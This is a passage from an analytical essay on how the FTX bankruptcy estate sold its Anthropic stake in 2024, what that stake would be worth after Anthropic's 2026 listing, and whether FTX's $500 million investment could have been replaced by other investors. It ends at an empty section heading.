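Clawback cases in the FTX bankruptcy generally began with a demand letter from the estate's lawyers, according to the Delaware law firm Morris James. With Anthropic, the estate instead tried to sell its shares. Blockworks' *Is Amazon's investment in Anthropic a win for FTX creditors?* cites Bloomberg reporting that the estate had started a sale and paused it by June 2023. The US government and the customers who objected to the estate's plans also sought the shares, not the cash that Anthropic had received for them.

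The risk of a clawback suit against Anthropic was greatest in the first months after the collapse, when nobody knew what the shares would sell for, and it shrank as their price rose. Once the estate had sold the shares in 2024, it could no longer offer to return them. The usual two-year deadline for filing clawback suits passed that November.

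## How the bankruptcy estate sold the shares, and whether it sold too early

John J. Ray III, a restructuring specialist, led the team managing the FTX estate. The Anthropic shares were among the most valuable assets the team had to sell. They were also among the hardest to price, because they did not trade on any exchange and buyers needed confidential information to value them.

### The sale that stopped in 2023

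Perella Weinberg Partners, the investment bank advising the estate, first offered the stake to bidders in 2023, and the bidders spent months studying private information about it. In June, Semafor reported that the estate hoped to raise hundreds of millions of dollars. Later that month, the bank told bidders that the sale was on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Said to Halt Sale of Stake in Buzzy AI Startup Anthropic* (2023).

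Pausing the sale in June 2023 earned creditors at least $700 million. Coinspeaker's *FTX Suspends Sale of $500M Stake in Anthropic* cites a Semafor report from that month that put Anthropic's value at $4.6 billion. Clifton Bay, the former Alameda company that held the shares, had owned 13.5 percent of Anthropic after the Series B and owned 7.84 percent by January 2024. Its percentage in June 2023 was between those two figures, so the stake would have been worth between $360 million and $620 million. By waiting until 2024, the estate received $1.34 billion.

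### The request to the court

A bankrupt company in the United States generally needs a judge's permission to sell a major asset. On February 2, 2024, the estate asked John Dorsey, the Delaware bankruptcy judge, to approve procedures that would let it sell the shares all at once or in batches, privately or by auction, without filing a new motion for each sale. It also asked for a shortened timetable, with objections due on February 15 and a hearing on February 22, The Block reported. The estate's lawyers blacked out the price they were seeking, because bidders who knew it would have had less reason to offer more.

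Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake* reports that the estate told the court it would sell at "optimal" times following Anthropic's own fundraising. Anthropic had just restated its corporate charter on January 29 and its investor agreements on January 30. Companies normally do this when they close a funding round, so the estate probably filed its motion as soon as new investors had set a current price for the shares.

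The estate's lawyers argued that growing interest in AI had considerably raised the shares' value. They also warned that the market for young AI companies was volatile and that the estate might have only a short time to sell while demand was high. The Block's *Judge approves FTX plan to sell $1B stake in AI startup Anthropic* quotes this part of the motion. Unchained reports that the estate also wanted to avoid further dilution if Anthropic raised more money.

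Dilution was a weak reason to sell quickly. A new funding round would have reduced Clifton Bay's percentage of Anthropic, but it would also have brought the company more cash, so each existing share would have kept its value unless Anthropic sold the new shares for less than they were worth. The main risk of waiting was that the share price would fall.

### The customers' objection

Some FTX customers claimed the shares as their own because their deposits had paid for them. If they were right, they could claim all the profit on the shares. Otherwise the shares were part of the estate, and any profit would help to pay everyone FTX owed, including lenders and suppliers.

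David Adler, who told the court he represented some of the creditors, raised the issue at the February 22 hearing. The two sides settled it by adding wording to the order to protect the customers' rights. According to crypto.news' *FTX receives go-ahead to sell its stake in AI startup Anthropic*, the customers agreed to the sale as long as they could argue later that the proceeds were theirs.

Andrew Dietderich, a lawyer for the estate, told Dorsey that the estate was selling the Anthropic shares like everything else and "putting the money in the bank." The money would go into the same mixed accounts as the proceeds of other sales, and Dietderich saw no reason to think the customers had a better claim to it than to anything else the estate sold.

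This arrangement also protected the buyers, because the court let the estate sell the shares free of other people's claims. A customer who later won the ownership argument could pursue the cash but could not take the shares back. Without that protection, buyers would have demanded a discount for the risk of a lawsuit. Dorsey approved the procedures at the hearing, and the written order followed on February 29.

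### Two sales at one price

The estate sold the shares in two batches, both at $30.0045 a share.

| | First sale | Second sale |
|---|---|---|
| Date filed with the court | March 22, 2024 | May 31, 2024 |
| Number of buyers | 24 | 21 |
| Shares sold | 29,465,891 | 15,073,349 |
| Proceeds | $884,109,327 | $452,268,300 |

Together the sales brought in $1,336,377,627, about $836 million more than Alameda had paid.

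ATIC Third International Investment Company, which is linked to the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, agreed to pay $500 million for 16,664,167 shares, more than half of the first batch. The trading firm Jane Street, where Bankman-Fried and Ellison had worked before FTX existed, bought $100 million worth. Funds managed by Fidelity bought $45 million and the venture firm HOF Capital $30 million. Craig Falls, Jane Street's head of quantitative research, bought $20 million of shares for himself, as Unchained reported.

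Most of the other buyers took much smaller stakes. Some were funds set up by Forge and Hiive, which run marketplaces for shares in private companies. The Ford Foundation bought $5 million worth, and another charity, the Nathan Cummings Foundation, bought $1 million. The largest known buyer in the second sale was the venture firm G Squared, which paid $135 million for about 4.5 million shares, almost a third of the batch, according to figures in BeInCrypto's *Bankrupt FTX to Earn $800 Million from Anthropic Stake Sale* (2024).

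Grigera Naón wrote in November 2026 that Jane Street had spent $1.34 billion on the shares, but that is the total all the buyers paid in both sales. Jane Street bought 3,332,833 shares, or 7.5 percent of the stake, according to the list of buyers attached to Clifton Bay Investments' contract for the first sale. Adding Falls's personal purchase raises the figure to 9 percent. ATIC spent five times as much as Jane Street.

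### Anthropic's say over the buyers

The estate needed Anthropic's consent to transfer the shares under Anthropic's agreements with its investors, and the sale contract provided for that consent. One of those agreements covered rights of first refusal, which usually let a company or its existing shareholders buy shares on the terms an outsider has offered. The estate had told the court from the start that it planned to work with Anthropic on the sale.

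CNBC reported in March 2024 that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi investors on national security grounds but did not object to Mubadala. Excluding some of the world's richest potential buyers may have lowered the price, but nobody outside the process can tell by how much. Although the shares carried no votes, Anthropic had reasons to be selective, because a large shareholder can still seek information or business ties.

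The contract also lists an "M-SAFE" dated October 5, 2021, among the documents governing the stake. SAFE normally stands for "simple agreement for future equity," so Alameda almost certainly paid in October 2021 for a right to future shares and received its Series B stock the following spring. The parties amended the accompanying purchase agreement twice, the second time on April 27, 2022, two days before Anthropic announced the round. They may still have agreed on a maximum price in October, which is common in a SAFE.

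### What creditors received

The estate had $6.4 billion in cash before the first sale, according to Bloomberg's *FTX Cash Pile of $6.4 Billion Set to Jump* (2024). Selling the Anthropic shares increased that by about a fifth.

In October 2024 Dorsey approved the estate's plan to repay creditors. The consulting firm Analysis Group, which worked for the estate, quotes Ray as saying FTX was "poised to return 100% of bankruptcy claim amounts plus interest" to creditors other than governments. The first payments followed in February 2025, more than two years after the collapse.

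"100 percent" referred to the dollar value of each customer's account on November 11, 2022, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. Federal bankruptcy law fixes claims at the filing date, and Dorsey had confirmed in January 2024 that this applied to cryptocurrency. Cryptocurrency prices were very low that day, partly because of FTX's own collapse. Fortune (2024) gives the example of Solana, a cryptocurrency that traded at $16 on the filing date. A customer with 1,000 Solana tokens had a claim for $16,000, but buying the tokens back in April 2024 would have cost about $178,000.

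Fixing the size of customers' claims helped make full repayment possible, because the estate's assets, including the Anthropic shares and its own cryptocurrency, rose in value while its debts to customers stayed the same apart from interest. Many customers therefore received everything they were legally owed but still ended up much poorer than if FTX had kept their coins. This is one reason the later rise in Anthropic's value caused such resentment.

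### What the stake would be worth now

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. By then the company had split its stock ten for one. Clifton Bay's 44,539,240 shares would have become 445,392,400, and the estate's price of $30.0045 per share corresponds to about $3 after the split.

Investors in the public offering paid $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). At that price the former FTX stake was worth $37.0 billion, nearly 28 times what the estate had received. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, which raised the stake's value to $43.3 billion, according to Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026).

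The stake's lack of voting rights would probably not have reduced its value much. According to Anthropic's prospectus, non-voting Class N shares have the same rights as ordinary Class A shares except for voting and conversion. At the time of the offering, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and four other companies bought 313 million new Class N shares at $83 each, the same price the public paid.

Turning the whole stake into cash would have been harder. Existing shareholders sold only 23.6 million shares in the offering, and the FTX stake was almost 19 times as large. Shareholders usually have to wait months after a listing to sell their remaining shares, and selling 445 million shares would probably have pushed the price down. The $37.0 billion and $43.3 billion are therefore estimates of the stake's paper value.

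Much larger figures have also circulated. In October 2026, before the offering, EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) multiplied 7.84 percent by a possible valuation of $1.5 trillion to get $117.6 billion. But the percentage dates from January 2024, and Anthropic issued a great many new shares in the almost three years between then and the valuation. EconoTimes acknowledges in the article that its figure ignores this dilution, although the headline does not.

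Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. The new investors received 6.7 percent of the company, which would have diluted a 7.84 percent stake to 7.31 percent. Anthropic also held several other rounds between 2024 and 2026 and issued shares to employees.

By the time of the offering, the stake would have been about 2.5 percent of the company. Grigera Naón reported that a price of $78 a share, the top of the range Anthropic first proposed, would value the company at roughly $1.4 trillion. Dividing that valuation by the share price gives about 18 billion shares, and the stake's 445 million shares are 2.5 percent of that total. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2.5 percent is worth about $37 billion, less than a third of the $117.6 billion in the headline. Counting shares is safer than multiplying percentages, because a holder's share count changes only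 when the company splits its stock or the holder buys or sells.

The same method explains the "$35 billion windfall" in the headline of Grigera Naón's article. That figure is roughly what the entire FTX stake would have been worth at $78 a share. If Jane Street had kept all the shares it bought in March 2024, they would have been worth about $2.8 billion at the $83 offer price.

### Did the estate sell too cheaply?

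Bankman-Fried told the New York Times shortly before the listing that the sale frustrated him, and he criticized the managers who had taken over his companies. His lawyers had made a related argument before his sentencing in March 2024, that the customers' money had "always been available." If FTX had owned enough to repay everyone, the managers could be blamed for destroying much of its value.

He is right that the sale proved enormously expensive. At the offer price, the Anthropic shares alone would have been worth more than three times the $11.3 billion in ordinary currency that FTX owed its customers in June 2022. But he has an interest in making FTX look richer than it was. The shares were in a private company and later took months to sell, so they would not have helped FTX pay customers in November 2022.

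The estate sold at about the going rate in 2024, although Grigera Naón describes the buyers as getting "firesale prices." If 44,539,240 shares were 7.84 percent of Anthropic, the company had about 568 million shares on a fully diluted basis. At the sale price of $30.0045 each, it was worth $17.0 billion. Valuations reported in the preceding months were $15 billion and $18.4 billion.

The estate had also kept the right to look for better offers. Until the judge approved the first sale, it could bring in new buyers. If one of them offered more per share, the estate could take shares away from the buyers who had offered the least, unless those buyers raised their bids. The estate could also cancel the whole contract if its directors thought going ahead might conflict with their duties to creditors.

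Yet every buyer in both sales paid the same price. That suggests the estate set the price in advance, perhaps by copying the one from Anthropic's January funding round, and then looked for buyers willing to pay it. An auction might have raised more, especially for the second batch, which the estate sold ten weeks later without raising the price. The difference would probably have been small compared with the later rise in the shares' value. Even if bidding had doubled the price, the estate would have received $2.7 billion for shares worth $37.0 billion at the 2026 offering.

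The estate's sale of its Solana tokens is a better example of a low price. Fortune reported in April 2024 that the estate had sold nearly $2 billion of the tokens at a steep discount, which one angry creditor put at almost 75 percent. Most were locked, so the buyers could not resell them until later, but they could at least see the market price of unlocked tokens.

### Did it sell too early?

Nobody could have known in the spring of 2024 that Anthropic's shares would rise 28-fold in less than three years. The buyers included some of the world's most experienced investors, and any of them who was confident of such a rise could have offered far more than $30 a share. Suppose a buyer thought the shares would either reach the 2026 offer price, equivalent to $830 before the split, or become worthless. At $30 a share, the buyer would break even on average if the chance of success was about 3.6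 percent, ignoring any return for waiting and taking the risk. Many outcomes in between were also possible, so buyers may have thought such a large success even less likely.

The managers were also selling on behalf of creditors, whose claims in a bankruptcy are fixed. Once creditors have received those claims and any interest, the rest normally goes to the company's shareholders. Creditors therefore bear much of the loss if an asset falls in value but may get little of the profit if it rises.

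Imagine a bankrupt company that owes its customers $100 million. It has $90 million in cash and some shares it can sell today for $20 million. If it sells them, the customers are paid in full and $10 million is left for the company's own shareholders. If it waits, there is an equal chance that the shares will be worth $60 million or nothing. Waiting would raise the shares' average value to $30 million, but it would risk the customers' money for the shareholders' benefit. The customers would receive $100 million if the shares rose and only $90 million if they became worthless, or $95 million on average, while the shareholders' average would rise from $10 million to $25 million.

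FTX's lawyers told the court early in 2024 that they expected to repay customers in full, but Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* noted that this forecast depended partly on the Anthropic shares. If AI companies had lost favor with investors that summer, customers could have faced a shortfall. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Clear to Repay Customers as Firms Seek Slice of $1 Billion* (2024) reported that the plan Judge Dorsey approved that October allowed for shareholders to receive part of $1 billion in seized assets. The estate's managers would have had difficulty justifying keeping customers' money in one of Bankman-Fried's risky investments without asking the customers.

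The example leaves out a point in Bankman-Fried's favor, which is that creditors and shareholders can negotiate over who gets a surplus. A surplus of $30 billion would have given customers a lot to negotiate for. Many had missed out on the recovery in cryptocurrency prices and would have had a strong moral claim to the money, but they would still have needed to win that argument against the shareholders and government agencies.

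Creditors' need for cash is a less convincing reason for selling in March. Many customers had been waiting since 2022, but the sale did not get them paid sooner, because the estate put the proceeds in the bank and the court did not approve the repayment plan until October. The managers could have kept the shares for at least another six months without delaying repayment.

The estate would probably have made more money if it had waited about a year. In March 2025 Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $61.5 billion, 3.6 times the value implied by the estate's sales, but dilution made the gain per share smaller. If Anthropic had still had 568 million shares, each would have been worth $108. If it had already had about 1.8 billion shares, its pre-split count at the 2026 listing, each would have been worth $34. The true price was between those figures, which is more than the estate received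 per share in 2024, but possibly not several times as much.

Still, the managers had good reasons to sell before the plan was final. They were about to promise full repayment to creditors, who had to vote on the plan, and the promise was more believable if the estate already had the money than if repayment depended on the price of one start-up's shares. They also could not know that the price would go up. The US Marshals Service waited until October 2025 to sell the shares that Ellison and Singh had forfeited, and got about $141 each, more than four times the estate's price. Even that was only about a sixth of what the shares were worth at the offering a year later.

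### Keeping the shares for creditors

The estate could have avoided choosing when to sell by giving creditors the shares themselves. An equal split among a million users would have given each about 45 shares, worth $1,336 at the estate's sale price and about $37,000 at the 2026 offer price. In practice, customers would have received shares in proportion to what they were owed.

Giving the shares directly to FTX customers would have been nearly impossible. Buyers in the first sale had to confirm they were "qualified purchasers," which for an individual generally means having at least $5 million in investments. Most FTX customers could not have met that condition. American companies also generally have to start publishing detailed financial reports once 2,000 people hold a class of their shares, or 500 who do not meet the legal tests for wealth or financial expertise. Anthropic was still private,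 so it had a strong reason to refuse, and it had a say in who could own its stock.

A trust would have been more practical. It could have held all the shares as a single owner, sold them when a good opportunity came, and passed the money on to creditors. But if participation were mandatory, customers who needed cash in 2024 would have had to put some of their repayment into one risky company that paid no income. They would also have known little about how the company was doing, because Anthropic did not have to publish its accounts.

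A voluntary trust would have dealt with the main problem by letting each creditor choose between cash and an interest in the trust, exchanging $30.0045 of their claim for each share. Creditors who chose cash would have received the same amount as before, while those who took the risk would also have received the profit. A customer who exchanged $1,000 of a claim would have had shares worth about $27,700 at the 2026 offer price, before the trust's costs.

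The estate could also have combined the two approaches by selling the first batch for $884 million, as it did, and putting the second into a trust instead of selling it for $452 million. At the offer price, that second batch would have been worth $12.5 billion. The trust would have required Anthropic's agreement and careful legal work to comply with the rules on selling investments to the public. The managers had a reasonable case for avoiding that trouble in 2024, when the whole stake was worth about a sixth of the cash they would have after selling it.

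## Three answers to whether the money was replaceable

Anthropic received its $500 million in October 2021, regardless of what the estate later earned on the shares. There are three main views about what would have happened without that money. One is that other investors would have replaced it. Another is that Anthropic would have failed or stayed a minor lab. A view in between is that Anthropic would have raised some money, but later, in smaller amounts or from investors who wanted more in return.

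Few people have fully explained why they think the money was or wasn't replaceable. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, effective altruists who discussed the investment online mostly asked who would control Anthropic and whether it would have to return the money. Several of the most useful remarks since then are about Anthropic's first funding round or AI start-ups in general, so they apply only indirectly to FTX's investment.

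### Other investors would have replaced the money

Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's Series A and also invested in the Series B, comes closest to defending this view. He thinks prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. He believes that without his investment, venture capitalists would most likely have funded Anthropic from the start, as they funded several other companies founded by former OpenAI employees. By the same reasoning, other investors would most likely have replaced FTX's money.

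1. Anthropic's founders had helped build GPT-3 and had already raised $124 million, so by October 2021 they had an unusually strong reputation among people who understood AI.
2. GPT-3 had shown that large language models were promising, and well-informed investors could see this before ChatGPT made it obvious.
3. Some of those investors had hundreds of millions of dollars to spend and would have invested if Anthropic had asked them.
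4. Much richer investors did put money into Anthropic, starting with Google about a year after FTX.
5. Therefore, without Bankman-Fried, Anthropic would have raised about the same amount from others, soon enough and on good enough terms to develop in much the same way.

Anthropic named no venture capital firms among its investors in either of its first two rounds, which is an obvious objection to the third premise. Tallinn says this was because the founders did not want venture capitalists' pursuit of profit to play a big part in the company's early strategy. If he is right, the firms were absent more because of Anthropic's preferences than their own.

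Tallinn gave this explanation in reply to a critic of effective altruists' support for AI labs, who had suggested that Anthropic would have had a harder time starting up if he and Dustin Moskovitz had refused to invest. Tallinn answered that Anthropic would certainly have raised as much money without them, perhaps at a better valuation. He thought it plausible, though unclear, that having investors who shared its concerns had helped Anthropic recruit its first employees. The critic then accepted that venture capitalists would probably have supplied a few hundred million dollars anyway.

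Tallinn's opinion carries some weight because he took part in both rounds. But he also has a personal stake in the question. People criticize him for investing in a technology he considers dangerous, and that criticism is much weaker if Anthropic would have found the money elsewhere. He was also mainly talking about the $124 million Series A. FTX invested four times as much, although, as Tallinn points out, the company was further along by then. He could be right about the Series A even if no one else would have invested $500 million that autumn.

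Tallinn accepts as fair the criticism of his reasoning that investors should consider what would happen if everyone in their position followed the same policy. Suppose a lab needs $50 million, and three investors who worry about AI could each supply it. Each can truthfully say that he is replaceable, because one of the others would pay if he refused. But if all three refuse, the lab may get nothing. Much of Anthropic's early money came from people who shared its founders' concerns about AI, so it matters whether one imagines the company without FTX alone or without all of those investors.

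### Anthropic could not have done without the money

People who think the money was pivotal usually start by pointing out how little interest venture capitalists showed in Anthropic. Forbes' *Investing Superstar Yasmin Razavi Turned A $75 Million Check* (2026) reports that they "weren't sold" on the company in 2021, when it was trying to raise hundreds of millions of dollars. Daniela Amodei told the magazine that investors did not yet see AI as a "supersexy, exciting thing" to invest in.

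Anjney Midha, an early investor in Anthropic, says he introduced the founders to 22 venture capitalists and 21 of them said no. The episode description for his interview on the podcast The Twenty Minute VC also mentions the 21 refusals. According to Podcast Digest's summary of the interview, *The Early Days of Anthropic & How 21 of 22 VCs Rejected It*, most of the venture capitalists asked what GPT-3 was, and Anthropic lowered its target for the round from $500 million to $100 million.

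If that is correct, in October FTX supplied the amount the founders had hoped to raise in the spring but didn't. But the summary also lists Bankman-Fried and Amazon among those who helped complete the first round, though both invested later. It may have combined several rounds, in which case the $500 million target could belong to a different one.

No one of these sources contains the whole argument, but a full version would look like this.

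1. In October 2021 Anthropic had no product, almost no revenue and no more than about 40 employees, and most venture capitalists did not want to invest in it.
2. Nobody else was offering anything close to $500 million, and nobody would have done so soon afterwards.
3. Anthropic needed a sum of that size to hire researchers and rent computers on the scale required to compete with OpenAI.
4. What the money paid for, including the first version of Claude, attracted the later investors.
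5. Therefore, without Bankman-Fried, Anthropic would have run out of money or stayed small, and Google and Amazon would probably not have rescued it.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site, writes that "very few" people were willing to bet $500 million on Anthropic in 2021. But the argument requires that nobody else was willing, because one other investor would have been enough to replace the money. A better reason to believe the premise is that Bankman-Fried was an unusual buyer. He apparently consulted nobody before investing. Ramnik Arora, one of his executives, told the writer Michael Lewis that he had complained to Bankman-Fried afterwards that they knew nothing about the company. John Ray, whose team later sold the shares, described Anthropic to Lewis as just a group of people with an idea.

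Most investment firms decide more carefully than Bankman-Fried's group did. In 2023 Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture firm Spark Capital, wrote two long memos to persuade her colleagues to back Anthropic. Her $75 million investment was the largest the firm had ever made. Bankman-Fried's group had invested more than six times as much when Anthropic had achieved less.

Razavi's investment also bears on whether the later money depended on FTX's. Forbes reports that Anthropic's early funding was enough to build a first version of Claude but not to train it fully to compete with ChatGPT. Most traditional venture firms stayed away even after ChatGPT came out, because they feared spending billions on a company that seemed to have fallen behind. They would presumably have been even warier of a company without Claude. But Razavi explained her decision by saying "this was the team that built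 GPT-3," which would have been true without FTX's money.

Other writers rely on the size of the investment. Strom (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, attacks Anthropic partly on the ground that much of its original funding came from a round Bankman-Fried led. Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026), whose title means "the most regrettable investment in history," is more admiring and says the $500 million supported Anthropic's early research and development, before the company released Claude to the public.

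Both are right that the investment was large, since it made up 71 percent of the money from Anthropic's first two rounds. But neither article discusses who else might have invested, and the share alone doesn't show whether the money was replaceable. If one customer buys 71 percent of a bakery's bread, the bakery may depend on him completely, or other people may be waiting outside who would gladly have bought the same loaves.

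### Anthropic would have found less money, or found it later, or on worse terms

Nobody seems to have published a full argument for this view of FTX's investment, but one can be built largely from what Tallinn, Midha and Forbes report.

1. The founders' reputation would have brought in some money without Bankman-Fried, as it had in the Series A.
2. Few investors in late 2021 would have put $500 million into a company with no product, so Anthropic would have had to accept less or wait.
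3. The investors who took Bankman-Fried's place would probably have asked for something he did not get, such as voting rights, a board seat, a lower price or a product on the market soon.
4. A lab with less money and more demanding investors hires more slowly, runs fewer experiments and has less freedom to delay a release.
5. Therefore, Anthropic would have survived without Bankman-Fried, but it would have developed more slowly or less independently.

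Tallinn's account supports the third premise, although he was arguing for something else. He believes that venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic and that the founders wanted to keep the profit motive from shaping their early strategy. If he is right on both points, the most readily available money was the kind the founders were trying to avoid. Venture capital could have replaced the full amount FTX invested, but on worse terms for the company, so FTX's investment would have been only partly replaceable.

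Money from another investor could have come on very different terms. Bankman-Fried's group bought more than an eighth of Anthropic without voting rights. Razavi has a seat on the board and, according to Forbes, is the only Anthropic investor who does. A cloud provider might have cared less about votes and more about Anthropic renting its computers.

Price is another possible difference. In the online discussion of November 2022, one participant suggested that FTX might have overpaid for ideological reasons. The discussion also included a prediction that recovering anything close to the original $500 million would be very hard. The estate's sales in 2024 proved that prediction wrong, but the prediction suggests that the price did not look like an obvious bargain even a year after the deal.

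An investor with similar doubts in 2021 would have wanted a bigger share of the company for the same money. Bankman-Fried's group got about 13.6 percent for its $500 million, in a round that valued Anthropic at about $3.1 billion before the new money. At half that valuation, the same $500 million would have bought about 23 percent. Anthropic would have had the same amount to spend, but less room to sell shares in later rounds.

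How people feel about this loss of money or independence depends on what they think of Anthropic. Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that he considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious of the leading AI companies. People who agree may be glad that its largest early investor left the founders alone. Critics may wish the company had grown more slowly, although investors impatient for a product might have made the race between AI labs worse.

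### What the disagreement comes down to

The three answers differ mainly on the funding market of 2021 and 2022, whether the later investments depended on FTX's, and how much a delay matters.

| Disputed point | Replaceable | Pivotal | Less, later or on worse terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would others have supplied about $500 million in late 2021 or soon after? | Yes | No | Only part of it, or only after a wait or with more demands |
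| Would Google and Amazon have invested without FTX's money? | Yes, because of the founders and the growing interest in AI | Probably not, because FTX's money built what they invested in | Probably, but Anthropic would have had a weaker hand in negotiations |
| How much would a delay have mattered? | Little, because Anthropic could have caught up | A great deal, because it might never have caught up | Enough to change its research and releases, but not its survival |

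Tallinn and Midha disagree less about the funding market than they seem to. Most venture capitalists may well have turned Anthropic down, as Midha says, and Tallinn could still be right that it had no trouble raising money, because a company needs only a few investors to say yes. Whether the money was replaceable depends on how much those few could have supplied together. Venture capital firms were also not the only possible source. Forbes writes that Dario Amodei "quickly" raised $1.1 billion from billionaires, but about half of that sum came from Bankman-Fried's group and two of his executives, which makes it weaker evidence that Amodei could have done without Bankman-Fried.

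The later investments are harder to interpret because they may be partly a result of the FTX money. If Google and Amazon invested because of what Anthropic had become with the help of that money, their investments don't show that it could have been replaced in 2021. If they were mainly betting on the founders, who were there from the beginning, their interest is better evidence of what Anthropic could have raised then.

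It is also easy to argue about the wrong counterfactual. In *Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic*, an online discussion among effective altruists, participants asked whether Amazon could have backed a rival such as xAI or Inflection instead. One suggested that those companies had got going only because Anthropic's split from OpenAI had intensified the race. Another thought they would have started anyway once ChatGPT came out, but then noticed that one of them was imagining a world where Anthropic turned Amazon down and the other a world where Anthropic never existed. FTX's investment should instead be compared with a world without Bankman-Fried's money, where Anthropic would still have existed in October 2021 with the same founders and whatever was left of its first $124 million.

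Even people who agreed on how long Anthropic would have had to wait could disagree about whether the money was pivotal. A delay might have made it harder to attract investors, because Anthropic already looked behind in early 2023 and would have looked further behind if a lack of money had made it build Claude later. But ChatGPT made many people much more interested in AI. If that interest had reached Anthropic even without an early version of Claude, the company might have raised a larger round in 2023 and used it to make up for lost time.

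## Whether another investor would have paid in 2021 and 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and investors soon became much more willing to fund companies that build language models. Earlier deals are therefore the best guide to what Anthropic could have raised without Bankman-Fried. Six other AI start-ups with well-regarded founders raised money before ChatGPT's release, and none raised as much as $250 million, half of FTX's investment, in one round.

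### What similar companies raised

The table lists their main rounds from 2021 to late 2022, along with Microsoft's earlier investment in OpenAI.

| Company | Date | Sum | Lead investor | What it had to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2019 | $1 billion | Microsoft | GPT-2 and other research, but no commercial product |
| Cohere | September 2021 | $40 million | Index Ventures | Language models in limited testing with customers |
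| Cohere | February 2022 | $125 million | Tiger Global | Language models on sale to businesses |
| Adept | April 2022 | $65 million | Greylock and Addition | No product, but founders from Google and OpenAI |
| Inflection | May 2022 | $225 million | Not announced | No product, but co-founders of DeepMind and LinkedIn |
| AI21 Labs | July 2022 | $64 million | Ahren | A writing assistant and a large language model, both on sale |
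| Character.AI | 2021 or 2022 | About $43 million | Not announced | Two leading Google researchers, and a public chatbot from September 2022 |
| Stability AI | October 2022 | $101 million | Coatue and Lightspeed | Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator |

Character.AI did not announce its first round, so that figure comes from later counts of its total funding. Stability AI was best known for images rather than text, but it competed for the same investors.

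Excluding Microsoft's investment, the seven rounds total about $663 million, less than the $704 million Anthropic raised in its first two rounds. Alameda paid Anthropic $500 million, nearly eight times the median round of $65 million.

Cohere looked like a safer investment than Anthropic. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and almost every major language model since. Cohere was also close to selling its models to businesses. It announced its $40 million round about a month before Alameda paid Anthropic, when venture funding was near its peak.

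Inflection was more like Anthropic, because investors were betting mainly on its founders. Mustafa Suleyman had co-founded the AI lab DeepMind, and Reid Hoffman had co-founded LinkedIn. They started the company in early 2022 and raised $225 million within months, although technology shares were already falling. But Inflection had a venture firm behind it, which Anthropic did not. Hoffman was a partner at Greylock, which helped set Inflection up, so the company could turn to people who already knew it well.

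Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI shows that a language-model lab without a commercial product could raise far more than $500 million. But Microsoft was a strategic investor, one that invests partly to win business or influence. OpenAI made Microsoft its preferred partner for selling new technology and agreed to use Microsoft's cloud exclusively, so some of Microsoft's money would come back as payment for computing. A venture fund cannot arrange this. Google was reportedly discussing an investment of at least $200 million in Cohere in October 2022, so at least one other large technology company was interested in such labs before ChatGPT.

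### Other start-ups with nothing to sell

Apart from Anthropic, no language-model start-up without a product appears to have raised close to $500 million from ordinary investors in 2021 or 2022, though companies in other fields did.

PsiQuantum, which is trying to build a useful quantum computer, raised $450 million in July 2021 at a valuation of about $3.15 billion. The asset manager BlackRock led the round. Anthropic's Series B was slightly larger, at $580 million and a valuation of about $3.7 billion. In December 2021 Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is trying to build a fusion power plant, raised more than $1.8 billion. Tiger Global led that round two months before it led Cohere's. Altos Labs, which studies how to rejuvenate cells, launched in January 2022 with $3 billion.

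So investors less reckless than Bankman-Fried would also have put half a billion dollars into a company with nothing to sell. But PsiQuantum was about five years old and in its fourth major round, and Commonwealth Fusion had successfully tested a very powerful magnet, a crucial part of its design, three months before it announced its funding. Altos was new, but biotechnology investors are used to funding years of research before a company sells anything, and few investors thought of language models that way in 2021.

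Venture funds also usually limit how much of their money they will put into one company, which makes very large investments difficult. A $1 billion fund with a 15 percent limit could invest at most $150 million, so Anthropic would have needed four such funds to replace Alameda's $500 million. According to Huxiu, Matt Murphy, a partner at Menlo Ventures, recalls that even in 2023, buying into Anthropic at a valuation of more than $4 billion before it had any revenue did not fit any fund's normal rules.

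The price would have been another obstacle. AI21 Labs was worth $664 million after its 2022 round, and Stability AI about $1 billion. If new investors had valued Anthropic at $1 billion before their investment, roughly a third of the Series B figure, the founders would have had to sell a third of the company to raise $500 million, or a fifth to raise $250 million. Founders who wanted to keep control would have had a good reason to raise the smaller sum, even if investors had offered the larger one.

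### Why the comparison may mislead

The table shows what companies raised, which may be less than investors would have given them. Adept, for example, might have decided that $65 million was enough for its first year even if it could have raised $150 million. Anthropic had more reason than most to ask for a large sum because it wanted to train and study very large models.

The lack of a known rival offer to Anthropic from late 2021 also does not show that nobody else would have invested. Once the company had $500 million in the bank, it had little reason to find out who else would have paid, so the absence of another offer is unsurprising.

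Anthropic's team was exceptional even among these companies. Its Series A announcement listed the team's earlier research on GPT-3, learning from human preferences, and scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably with more data and computing power. An investor who believed the scaling laws had reason to think a bigger investment would produce a better model. But anyone hoping for quick sales would have been disappointed. When Anthropic announced its Series B in April 2022, Dario Amodei said the company was still "gradually assembling the pieces" for usable AI systems.

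FTX's investment may even have made some of the later rounds larger. Inflection's $225 million became public about two weeks after Anthropic's Series B, so its investors had probably already made up their minds, but AI21 Labs and Stability AI raised money months later. Their investors knew that somebody had valued a lab with no product at billions of dollars, which may have made their own deals look more reasonable.

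### Why the date matters

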